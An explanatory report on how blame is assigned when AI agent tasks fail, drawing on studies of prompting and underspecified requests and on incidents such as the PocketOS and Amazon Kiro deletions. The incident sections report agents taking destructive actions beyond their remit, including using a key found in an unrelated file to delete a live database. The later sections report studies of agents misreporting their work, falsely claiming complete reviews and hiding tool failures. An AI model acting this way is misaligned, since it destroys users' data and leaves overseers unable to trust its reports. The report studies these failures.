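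When a booking fails, the request is the only part of the process that the user can read in full. They wrote it, it is still on the screen, and they can change it with little effort. They can't see how the agent read Friday's calendar, and they can't repair the booking site. In Weiner's terms, the request is a cause that the user controls, which makes it a natural target for blame. Because users can change the request, they may easily conclude that it caused the failure.

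Advice on prompting may encourage users to blame their own requests. Ordinary training in "prompt engineering", the craft of writing instructions for AI models, covers techniques such as giving the model a role and adding examples. Users who think success depends on technique may see a failure as their own lack of skill. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a novice who watched such a tutorial and then practiced with ChatGPT, starting out confident and ending up "frustrated with my communication skill with AI". *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed prompts by students who had also named wording as a main obstacle. These people were using chatbots and code generators, so their comments don't show how common the reaction is among users of agents.

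### Bad request or bad tool?

Some experienced users say the user is at fault. One reader objected to a paper on AI models that invent citations because it had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader thought too weak to use. *Hallucination as a User Error*, an Economist Writing Every Day post by one of the paper's co-authors, predicts that people will come to blame invented citations on the user, who should have picked a better model, written a better prompt or known that the task was unsuitable.

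Users are blaming their instructions only when they complain about their prompt. Choosing a weak model or an unsuitable task is a mistake in delegation, which rewording the prompt won't fix.

The natural reply is that a tool for the public should cope with the requests the public writes. A company can expect people who buy a drill to know what drills do. But if it advertises an agent that takes orders in everyday language, it has little reason to blame customers for writing that way.

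*Should I Give Up Now?* (Tie, Yao and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this reply. The researchers watched 21 students and five professional developers build a web page with ChatGPT, without any training in prompting. Failures persisted even when the prompts were well formed. About a third of the causes they recorded lay with the user, such as a vague question or a skimmed answer. The rest lay with ChatGPT, which ignored instructions or lost track of earlier messages. The split was almost the same when they repeated the study with GPT-5.1. However, many failures had several causes, and the researchers had to use their own interpretation to identify them. They also concede that some apparent ChatGPT failures may partly reflect poor prompting.

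Participants could not always tell whether they or ChatGPT had caused a problem. One, whose revised prompts kept producing the same answer, said, "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT." Another broke the page by renaming a file, not realizing that ChatGPT's code depended on the old name. Tie and colleagues give this as an example of users introducing errors and later blaming ChatGPT for them.

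The reply has limits too. One participant asked only how to create a web page in HTML, and no tool could have worked out from this which page they wanted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a fair standard, which is that a programming request is underspecified if the missing information would stop an expert from succeeding. By that standard, the restaurant request was good enough if a competent human assistant with the same message and access would have booked a suitable table.

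Users can't protect themselves simply by writing more, either. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models followed each stated requirement less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy dropping by as much as 19%. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. Still, telling users to write a better prompt is poor advice unless they are also told what to add.

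### What people change after a failure

Lucchetti and colleagues examined 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. A student saw a few examples of what a short program should produce and described the program in words. A language model then wrote the code, and software tested it. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or give up. One problem was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained the arithmetic correctly but didn't mention rounding to two decimal places, and the code failed. After the student added that instruction, the new code passed.

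For 33 of the problems, experienced teachers listed the facts that a description needed. Students' last attempts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all of these facts and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The comparison probably overstates the effect a little, because the teachers drew up the lists partly by looking at what successful descriptions contained.

The researchers then tested vocabulary separately by swapping terms in the students' prompts and running them again on two newer models. Replacing loose terms with the correct technical ones did not reliably improve results. Some loose terms did do harm, and wording mattered most where it gave the model wrong information. For example, calling a list a "set" lowered the success rate, probably because "set" means something else in programming.

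Many students nevertheless kept adjusting the wording. Some got stuck in loops, where their edits led back to an error they had already seen. These students eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. Most of the loops involved a missing fact, yet three quarters of the edits in them only rewrote what was already there. Of the 44 attempts that escaped from a loop, 13 did so through a new fact, 20 through more detail about an old one, and only seven through a trivial edit.

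So the students had good reason to suspect their request, but many misidentified the problem with it. The examples in front of them also showed the rounded total, a hint that the restaurant user doesn't get from "No suitable table." But the students wrote their prompts in early 2023 for a model that is now old, and a current one might well round a bill without being told.

Ma and colleagues tested whether people can learn to look for missing information. They randomly assigned 30 novices to two kinds of training. One group watched a 20-minute tutorial on prompting and practiced with ChatGPT. The other practiced only stating requirements, while a tutoring program pointed out what they missed or got wrong. Before and after the training, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce a simple game and a specialized chatbot.

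Scores rose by 19.1 percentage points with the requirements training and by 0.7 with ordinary training, which the paper's abstract rounds to 20% and 1%. The score combined the quality of the requirements with the quality of the model's output. Output quality alone rose by 12.7 points in the requirements group, so the improvement didn't come only from grading people on what they had been taught. The group also spent longer on their prompts afterwards, 19 minutes against 14, and this extra effort may explain part of the gain.

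The two groups also revised differently. After seeing what their chatbot prompt produced, five of the 15 people with ordinary training changed nothing, eight made only superficial edits, and two changed a requirement. In the requirements group, eight of 15 made meaningful changes to the requirements. But that group averaged only 41% on the final test, which suggests that people who know to look for missing requirements can still overlook many of them.

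Tie and colleagues saw a similar habit with the older versions of ChatGPT. After a failure, participants rephrased the prompt 25 times without adding anything, and supplied more code or details 16 times. With GPT-5.1, they only rephrased nine times and added code or details 13 times, though only a handful of people took part.

### What a missing detail costs

People may leave requirements out of their requests partly because models often meet them anyway. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements on three kinds of task, such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, the model met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't mention it. Models did well on unstated formatting requirements but much worse on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveler about bad weather.

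These guesses are also unstable. When developers updated a model, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to suffer a drop of more than 20%. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

Suppose an update changes a booking agent's interpretation of "near" from a fifteen-minute walk to a five-minute one. A request that has worked every Friday now fails, and the user will naturally blame the agent, since the request hasn't changed. But the update caused the failure only because the request didn't specify a distance, and on Mackie's account both the update and the omission are causes. A user who had always written "within fifteen minutes' walk" would not have noticed the update.

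To measure what gaps cost, researchers take complete tasks and remove details. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, did this with 48 computer tasks, five models including GPT-5.6 Sol, and four harnesses, meaning the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. They made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules either vague or missing. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all the original rules. The averages over 20,160 runs were:

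| Gap in the information | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

With the rules missing, the agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke a rule. A user would see a completed task and might not notice anything wrong. An agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing, but some of the rules protected things like stored passwords, which a careful assistant might have left alone without being told.

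Some of the missing information would have come from tool descriptions, which are part of the environment, rather than from the user's request. The table therefore can't show how much the wording of a request matters by itself.

Missing details hurt research agents, which search for sources and write reports, less severely. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that leaving out a single key detail often made their answers less complete but did not make their citations less accurate. Removing limits on the scope of a question did more damage than removing the user's preferences.

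None of this shows how often ordinary requests fail, because the researchers chose which details to remove. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran every shortened task several times to check how much each removal mattered. They sorted the missing details by whether the agent always failed without them, sometimes failed, or reliably filled them in. On 100 tasks with a mixture of all three kinds, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every full version in at least one of three attempts, but it completed 47% of the shortened versions.

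### What agents recover by asking

Opus 4.5's score rose from 47% to 78% when Pu and colleagues let it ask a simulated user questions. So a good part of the loss came from the agent having nobody to ask, not just from the short request.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in programming. They shortened the descriptions of 500 software problems and compared agents given the full description, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user they had to question. Questioning the user improved results by up to 74% over the short description alone. With questioning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved with the full description, while the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

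The agents almost never asked questions unless the researchers prompted them to. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing for 44% of the incomplete descriptions when told only that it could ask, and for 18% when told that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction.

More recent agents vary just as widely. In Pu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of runs on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of them. On a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Users can also discourage questions. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions instead of 186 and recovered less of the lost performance. A user who tells an agent not to interrupt them accepts more of the risk that it will guess wrong.

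Agents from mid-2026 still seldom ask for clarification. Huang and colleagues tested four harnesses, the software built around a model. When information was vague or missing, agents asked in only about 10% of runs with three of the harnesses and 27% with the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so whoever built the harness is partly responsible when an agent doesn't ask.

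Nobody answered the questions in those runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it had with full information. By that estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists, and when the rules were missing, the estimated rise was only from zero to 3.2%.

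Vague words can mislead an agent more than missing ones. In Huang and colleagues' results, agents did better with a vague goal than with no goal, but the estimate reverses the order, with success at 31.6% for vague goals and 36.6% for missing ones. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete gap could make them stop and ask. "Quiet" is also a vague word, and because the agent can start searching for it immediately, it may never notice that there was a choice to make.

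Developers can train agents to ask about vague instructions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of them in one test. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often leveled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. Its small trained model did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1, because the training favored relevant questions that users could answer. The simulated users in these experiments answer at once and don't get annoyed, so the results probably overstate how much asking would help with real people.

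### Who is at fault for a gap in the booking request?

An agent that can send messages is able to ask, so in Malle and colleagues' account, its blame for not asking depends on whether it should have asked. That depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with asking. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, delays the work and can wear down the user's confidence in the agent.

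Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 60% sure that "near" means within five minutes' walk, and that a wrong guess would take the user 20 minutes to sort out. Guessing would then take up an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes of the user's time. If answering a question takes one minute, the agent should ask. But if the user is on a plane and few tables are left, they could all be gone before the user answers. The agent would then do better to reserve a table that can be canceled and tell the user what it assumed.

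Sometimes only the user has the information the agent needs. For example, an agent might book a quiet seafood restaurant, and the user might have to cancel because their guest is allergic to shellfish. If the agent had no record of the allergy and nothing in the request hinted at it, the instructions are at fault and most of the blame belongs to the user. The agent is not entirely blameless, because a thoughtful human assistant might have checked before choosing seafood. But if agents had to ask about everything that could matter, users would have to answer a long list of questions before every booking.

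The agent could have filled other gaps by looking up the missing information. Suppose the company has two offices, and the agent searched around the wrong one, where everything was full. The user's calendar, which the agent was allowed to open, gave the right address. The request was incomplete, but a competent assistant would have managed with it, so the agent is to blame. If the user had blocked access to the calendar, the agent should have asked for the address. Vijayvargiya and colleagues make a similar distinction between how a program should behave, which only the user can explain, and which files to change, which an agent can find out for itself. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they could not find there.

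"Quiet" and "near" are different again, because no calendar or website could have told the agent what this user meant by them. The user left them open, and the agent set its own limits, such as five minutes' walk, without asking. Both are at fault, but the agent more so. When the search came back empty, only the agent knew that its limits might be the reason. The user couldn't have known when writing the request that morning that ten minutes instead of five would make the difference. The agent only had to ask, "Can I look a bit further away?" If it had asked and the user had ignored the question, most of the blame would shift to the user.

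A user who asks for a table near the office and hears only that there was no suitable one can't tell whether the agent searched around the wrong office or searched too small an area. If they try again with the full address and "up to ten minutes' walk", the new request could fix either problem. They may then conclude that the old request was to blame, even if the agent already had the right address.

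## When are outside services, tools and permissions blamed?

In public disputes over failed agent tasks, those involved tend to blame something another party controlled. After a coding agent deleted a company's database in April 2026, the founder blamed the hosting provider and the agent's maker, while the provider's chief executive blamed the customer's AI. Amazon had no other party to blame for a December 2025 outage because it had supplied the agent, the permissions and the engineers. It blamed the permissions rather than the agent, which it sells.

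Someone using an agent to book a restaurant has much less information than these companies. They usually learn of the booking site's faults through the agent, so those faults can look like the agent's own.

### Outside faults that look like the agent's

If an agent reports only that it found no suitable table, the user may not realize that the booking site was down. A redesign of the site is even harder to spot. Suppose the site moves its evening times to a second tab, and the agent reads only the first and finds no tables for dinner. The same request worked last Friday, so the user will probably think the agent has become worse.

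Other faults give the agent false information. A site might display "no availability" when groups of six have to book by phone, or show a table as free when somebody took it ten minutes ago. The agent repeats what the site displayed, and the user later finds out that it was wrong.

Blocked access can make an agent's correct work look wrong. Cursor, a program in which AI agents write and run code, can confine an agent's commands to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. In a post on Cursor's forum, *The configuration settings for sandboxing and auto-run are lacking*, a user explains that the tests for their code need a database that the sandbox cannot reach. Inside the sandbox, those tests would fail even if the code were correct. Someone who saw only the failed tests might suspect the agent's code, and the agent might try to fix correct code.

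Credentials that give an agent more access than its task requires don't make the task fail, and they may do no harm for months. But if the agent makes a mistake, the extra access means the mistake can do more damage. Users may not know how much access they have given. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, another forum user had not realized that Cursor could run commands on all the files on their computer. The access came partly from Cursor's settings and partly from the user's choice to open the computer's top-level folder as the workspace.

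The opposite mistake is to blame an ordinary obstacle that the agent handled badly. Suppose the booking site shows a message that the session has expired and the page needs reloading. If the agent gives up and reports that the site was not working, the user will blame the site. As with judging a request, the standard is whether a competent human assistant with the same access would have got past the obstacle. An assistant would have reloaded the page, so the agent is at fault.

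Most of the experiments described so far gave participants no way to blame the environment. Even the few that did, such as Furlough and colleagues' study of human-robot teams, don't show whether a user who sees only a bad outcome would think of an outage.

Disputed incidents offer more detail. They show how people argue about blame, but not how often each cause occurs, because they become public when the loss was dramatic or somebody had a reason to talk.

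### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's test system. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent found that its login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the hosting provider Railway. It looked for an access key, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database. The backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings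 from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane accused Cursor of advertising protection against destructive commands and failing to provide it. PocketOS had written its own safety rules for the agent and was paying for the most expensive type of model. Crane mentioned the model to preempt the objection that the company should have used a better one.

Crane criticized Railway more harshly. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway gave no warning that the same key could delete data. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane wrote that Railway also kept the backups in the same volume as the original data, and quoted a line from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane blamed the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and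 left the AI model's responsibility for later. The post lists no decision by PocketOS among the failures.

### What Railway and Cursor replied

According to Crane, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded that such a deletion should not have been possible. A few days later, he emphasized the customer's part in a statement to ABC News, blaming a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a key with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). He also conceded that the agent had used an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. "Granted" is misleading if Crane is right that the agent went looking for the key and found it.

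In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explained that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab wrote that keys with narrower access existed, but admitted that Railway had not made it obvious which key to choose and that the easiest route produced one with too much access.

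Abdelwahab also corrected Crane on the backups. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane had blamed Railway for destroying backups that still existed, but his mistake was understandable because a fault in the environment had misled him about the extent of the damage. Railway's screens and documentation both suggested that the backups were gone, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still had not told him whether it could recover them.

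ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib does not report a reply from either. Cursor's general advice puts much of the responsibility on users. In *Auto-review Run Mode*, a post about a feature that decides which commands need approval, Cursor calls the feature a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and tells users who want strict control to approve commands themselves. Cursor was not commenting on PocketOS there, but its advice fits poorly with the advertised protections that Crane quoted.

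### What critics said about PocketOS

The Daily WTF, a website about software mishaps, called the deletion "also a PocketOS failure". It criticized the company for leaving a key in plain text, not understanding how its backups worked and having no recent copy elsewhere. It also faulted Railway for deleting backups along with the volume and for its coarse permissions.

Crane had claimed that nobody could limit a Railway key by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab's list shows that customers can limit a key to a single project, or to the live or test system within it. But when The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a key, they found no way to limit it to particular operations. A key that could change domains on the live system could therefore also delete the live data. Crane overstated the problem, but choosing the narrowest suitable key might not have prevented the deletion.

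The Daily WTF's argument about Cursor was weaker. It pointed out that Cursor asks for approval before an agent uses another company's connector, unless the user has waived this, and suggested that PocketOS had turned the protection off. But the command in Crane's post is an ordinary terminal command, so the rule for connectors may not have applied, and the post does not give PocketOS's approval settings. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter quoted a later message from Crane's account saying that the agent had been in "plan mode". According to Cursor's marketing, an agent in this mode can only read until the user approves a plan. Another commenter did not believe the claim, but if it is true, Cursor deserves more of the blame.

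Many other commenters on Hacker News blamed Crane, often for not accepting any responsibility. An account that presents itself as Crane's replied that the company had followed Cursor's rules, thought its keys were protected and trusted a widely used provider's backups. A few commenters defended Crane, arguing that customers have to trust vendors' promises at some point. Another commenter thought a human could easily have made the same mistake.

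They also disagreed about whether a confirmation step would have helped. Several argued that an agent trying to delete the volume would have confirmed the deletion, so only narrower permissions could have stopped it. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. One commenter had built APIs in which the first request returns a list of everything that would be deleted and a code needed for the second request. An agent might stop after reading the list, but it might also send the code anyway.

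The table lists the main conditions behind the outage:

| Condition | Who could have changed it | Who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix | Cursor and Anthropic, in part | The founder and Railway |
| The agent could read a file containing the key | PocketOS | Critics |
| The key could delete live data | Railway, and perhaps PocketOS | The founder and Railway |
| The command ran without a person's approval | Cursor, and perhaps PocketOS through its settings | The founder blamed Cursor, critics the settings |
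| Railway's API deleted the volume at once | Railway | The founder, and Railway in part |
| The backups seemed to have gone | Railway | The founder |
| PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | PocketOS | Critics |

The live database would not have disappeared if the agent had asked for help or had not found a usable key, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. If the backups had stayed visible, or PocketOS had kept a recent copy elsewhere, the company could have recovered much sooner. On Mackie's account of causes, people can truthfully call any of these factors a cause, and each party had reasons to name some rather than others.

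When Crane wrote the post, he had customers to answer to, had contacted lawyers and still needed Railway to find the data. His tone changed after the recovery. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said he had always loved Railway's tools and proposed working together to improve them.

Railway had to reassure its other customers, and it also wants people to use agents on its platform. In the post, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent and its newer connector for AI tools, with which Abdelwahab claims an agent cannot "go rogue". The post also describes a product called Guardrails, but its two restrictions at the time covered web domains and network connections. Neither would have stopped the deletion, whereas the 48-hour delay would have made it reversible. The critics had no such financial interest, but they already knew the outcome when they judged which precautions were obvious.

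Outside accounts also blamed different causes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the harm directly to the agent's "autonomous decision". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also mentions the broad key. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system, although according to Crane, nobody knowingly made that decision.

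Some journalists confused the companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, holds the agent responsible and wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Leib at one point describes Cursor as a Railway product. A reader of Leib's article could conclude that one company had supplied both the agent and the faulty API, but the dispute was partly about how to divide the blame between two companies.

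### The Amazon Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that shows customers what they are spending failed in one region. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service ran on.

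Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them. One senior employee said engineers had let AI resolve an issue "without intervention" in at least two recent outages, and called the outages foreseeable. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

Amazon's published reply blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", treating user error and misconfigured access as the same cause. Amazon argued that the misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a manual change. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was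 Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take.

The two accounts differ more over how to describe the events than over what happened. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief and "extremely limited", but does not deny that Kiro deleted anything. It calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". Yet the Financial Times quotes Amazon as attributing "both instances" to user error and saying that the second did not affect a customer-facing cloud service. Amazon's statements are consistent if the second event disrupted only something internal. The newspaper kept to its version, and a later report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, again referred to at least two incidents.

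Calling a misconfigured role "user error" is odd unless the engineer who used Kiro also configured it, and neither account explains who did. If an administrator set the permissions, the engineer might have been surprised too. In this report, the permissions count as part of the environment, even though the user's own employer controlled them.

Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake is sound but incomplete. Gizmodo accepted it, but replied that in this case an AI agent had made the mistake. The wide permissions allowed Kiro to delete the setup, but they don't explain why it chose to. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need to compare how often engineers and Kiro choose deletion when they face the same problem with the same permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but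 the article gives no figures.

The conditions were:

| Condition | Who stressed it |
|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the setup | The Financial Times' sources |
| The engineer's role allowed this | Amazon |
| No second person had to approve the change | Employees, and Amazon indirectly by requiring peer review afterwards |
| The engineers let Kiro proceed | A senior employee, and Amazon indirectly by pointing to Kiro's default |

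The blame depends partly on how the engineers let Kiro proceed, which is not known. If Kiro asked for authorization and an engineer approved a request that clearly described the deletion, that engineer deserves much of the blame. If somebody had turned the requests off, the engineer may never have seen the plan, and Kiro's choice matters more. The default Amazon described does not show which of these happened.

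Amazon has an interest in blaming access controls, because doing so protects both a product and a company policy. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Blaming access controls also suggests a familiar remedy, since companies already know how to tighten permissions. But Amazon does sometimes blame its software, and Engadget notes that it attributed a much larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software.

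The anonymous employees had interests too. Some were skeptical of the AI tools and the pressure to use them, and an outage caused by Kiro supported their case. This doesn't justify dismissing what they reported, but it does give readers a reason to want to see Amazon's internal review.

### Permissions as a shared cause

An agent can do serious damage only if something allows it to, so people can nearly always blame a permission as well as the agent's bad choice. Both explanations can be right, and blame then depends on what each party could have expected. Whoever sets the permissions should allow for agents sometimes choosing badly, and an agent should not treat being able to do something as a reason to do it.

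In the PocketOS case, hardly anyone blamed the request. The company had assigned a routine task and written rules against destructive commands. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice to an agent, and that real protection has to come from the keys and services it uses. A key that cannot delete data protects that data even if the agent ignores its instructions. Many critics agreed with Crane's conclusion but thought the founder should have known this beforehand.

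Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that looking for the person who gave an agent too much authority misses part of the problem. Users authorize a task and permissions control single operations, but the harm appears in the outcome. Someone might approve 47 steps that each look reasonable without seeing where they lead. On this view, Amazon's engineers had authorized help with coding, but nobody had authorized Kiro to decide that deleting a live setup was the right fix.

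The argument explains why a record of approvals may not settle who is to blame. It fits the PocketOS deletion less well, because a single command did the damage and a limit on that operation would have prevented it. The argument also works only if the user can describe an acceptable outcome in advance, which is difficult for open-ended tasks.

Suppose a user lets a booking agent pay deposits by card, and it reserves a quiet table for Friday with a nonrefundable $200 deposit. The user allowed payments, the agent chose this one, and the site showed the refund rule only in small print. Either a $50 limit on the card or a question from the agent would have prevented the loss. If the user notices only the charge on the card statement, they may blame the restaurant for its terms, although the restaurant didn't know what the user had meant to authorize.

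## How does the agent's own account shift the blame?

A user who didn't watch the steps often has only the agent's explanation of why a task failed. That explanation can shift blame to the agent, the user or a website, whether or not it is true. In experiments, people preferred machines that blamed themselves, and in one experiment it made no clear difference whether the machine was actually at fault. Recent tests show that agents often misreport their work, though they falsely claim success much more often than they invent excuses.

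### How an agent explains a failure

When a user asks why there is no table, the language model behind the agent answers the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit its context. The context contains the request, the agent's earlier messages, the user's question and some or all of the trace. Unless the model can open saved logs, it has no other record of the task.

If the trace is still in the context, the model can look up which pages the agent opened and what the site returned. On long tasks, however, the software often replaces older steps with a summary to save space, and a new session may start with only a few notes. The model then has to guess the missing steps, and its account can read as smoothly as one based on the records.

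Even a complete trace shows more about what the agent did than about why. If the agent misread Friday's calendar, the trace may contain the calendar page and the conclusion "Friday is full", but not how the agent got from one to the other. If the agent then said "I confused two columns", that would be a guess, though perhaps a good one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations of their reasoning left out what had driven their answers.

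The wording of a user's question can also influence how an agent explains a failure. Language models tend to echo views that users have expressed, a tendency called sycophancy. After the same failed booking, an agent could blame itself if asked "Did you ignore my instructions?" and blame the website if asked "Was the site down?"

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails in February 2026 may have wrongly blamed itself. Yue, the Meta alignment director who called the episode a "rookie mistake", had told it to suggest deletions but not to act until she approved. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered this, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." But according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the rule had apparently dropped out of the model's working memory while it was processing her large inbox. If so, the agent didn't knowingly break the rule,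 although its reply suggests that it did. It may have "remembered" the rule only because Yue's question had just mentioned it.

The difference matters for blame because Malle and colleagues treat deliberate and accidental violations differently. It also matters for the remedy, because someone who believed the confession might write a sterner rule, which could be lost just as easily.

Agents can also be wrong about the damage. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin said that the agent told him he could not roll the database back, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. A user who believed the agent might have blamed Replit for having no usable backup.

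A person's confession is persuasive partly because someone who admits fault usually has something to lose. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they lack the capacities that a real apology requires. A rote apology could still be informative if the agent apologized only when it was at fault.

The same is true of excuses. In the invented table of 1,000 bookings, 388 fail, and the service is down in 100 of those. Suppose the agent blames the service in 90 of these 100 cases, but also in 29 of the other 288. It is right in 90 of the 119 cases where it blames the service, or 76%. If it blamed the service in half of the other 288, it would be right in 90 of 234, or 38%. Without any explanation from the agent, the user could already put the chance that the service was down at 26%. If an agent confessed to every angry user, its confession would provide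 no evidence, and the chance that it had made a mistake would stay at 39%.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done. It found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

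They also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated how well the task had gone. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only after the user complained that its code was discarding every command it was supposed to run. A user who trusted the agent's report might have looked for a fault in the server instead.

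The 37% figure comes from reports on all kinds of coding work, so it isn't the share of agents' excuses that are false. Smyth and colleagues measured whether agents admit that they haven't finished, which is closer to an account of failure. They gave 12 models up to five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates are probably lower on everyday tasks.

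An agent can shift blame without naming a cause by falsely claiming that it checked everything. If a booking agent checks six of the 15 restaurants near the office, finds no table and reports that it checked them all, the user will conclude that the area was full. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files for agents to review. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had seen at least part of every file. A user who later found a missed defect might think it was too subtle for the agent to catch, when the agent had never opened the file.

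When a tool fails without an error message, the agent may misrepresent what happened. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a tool that never returned a usable value. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. With a prompt like those companies use, it gave dishonest answers to 14.1% of 688 questions, meaning answers that misrepresented what had happened, whatever the reason. It never did this when the tool reported an error, but did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out.

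Sethi and colleagues' definition includes answers that treat missing data as zero or "none". If a fault in a booking site left its calendar blank, an agent that did this would report that the restaurant had no free tables. The user would then blame the restaurant's popularity instead of the booking site.

False reports can also hide an outside cause of failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disabled some of the agents' tools and asked for documents that didn't exist. According to Smyth and colleagues, the study found that agents would conceal these obstacles and report success. A user who discovers that the work is wrong will probably blame the agent's ability and never learn about the broken tool.

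### Do agents make excuses?

Agents rarely invented excuses in Sethi and colleagues' tests. An agent would be inventing an excuse if, for example, it said it couldn't look up account balances when it had a tool for that. Their percentages work out to about one such answer in 688 with the company-style prompt and about 12 with a neutral one.

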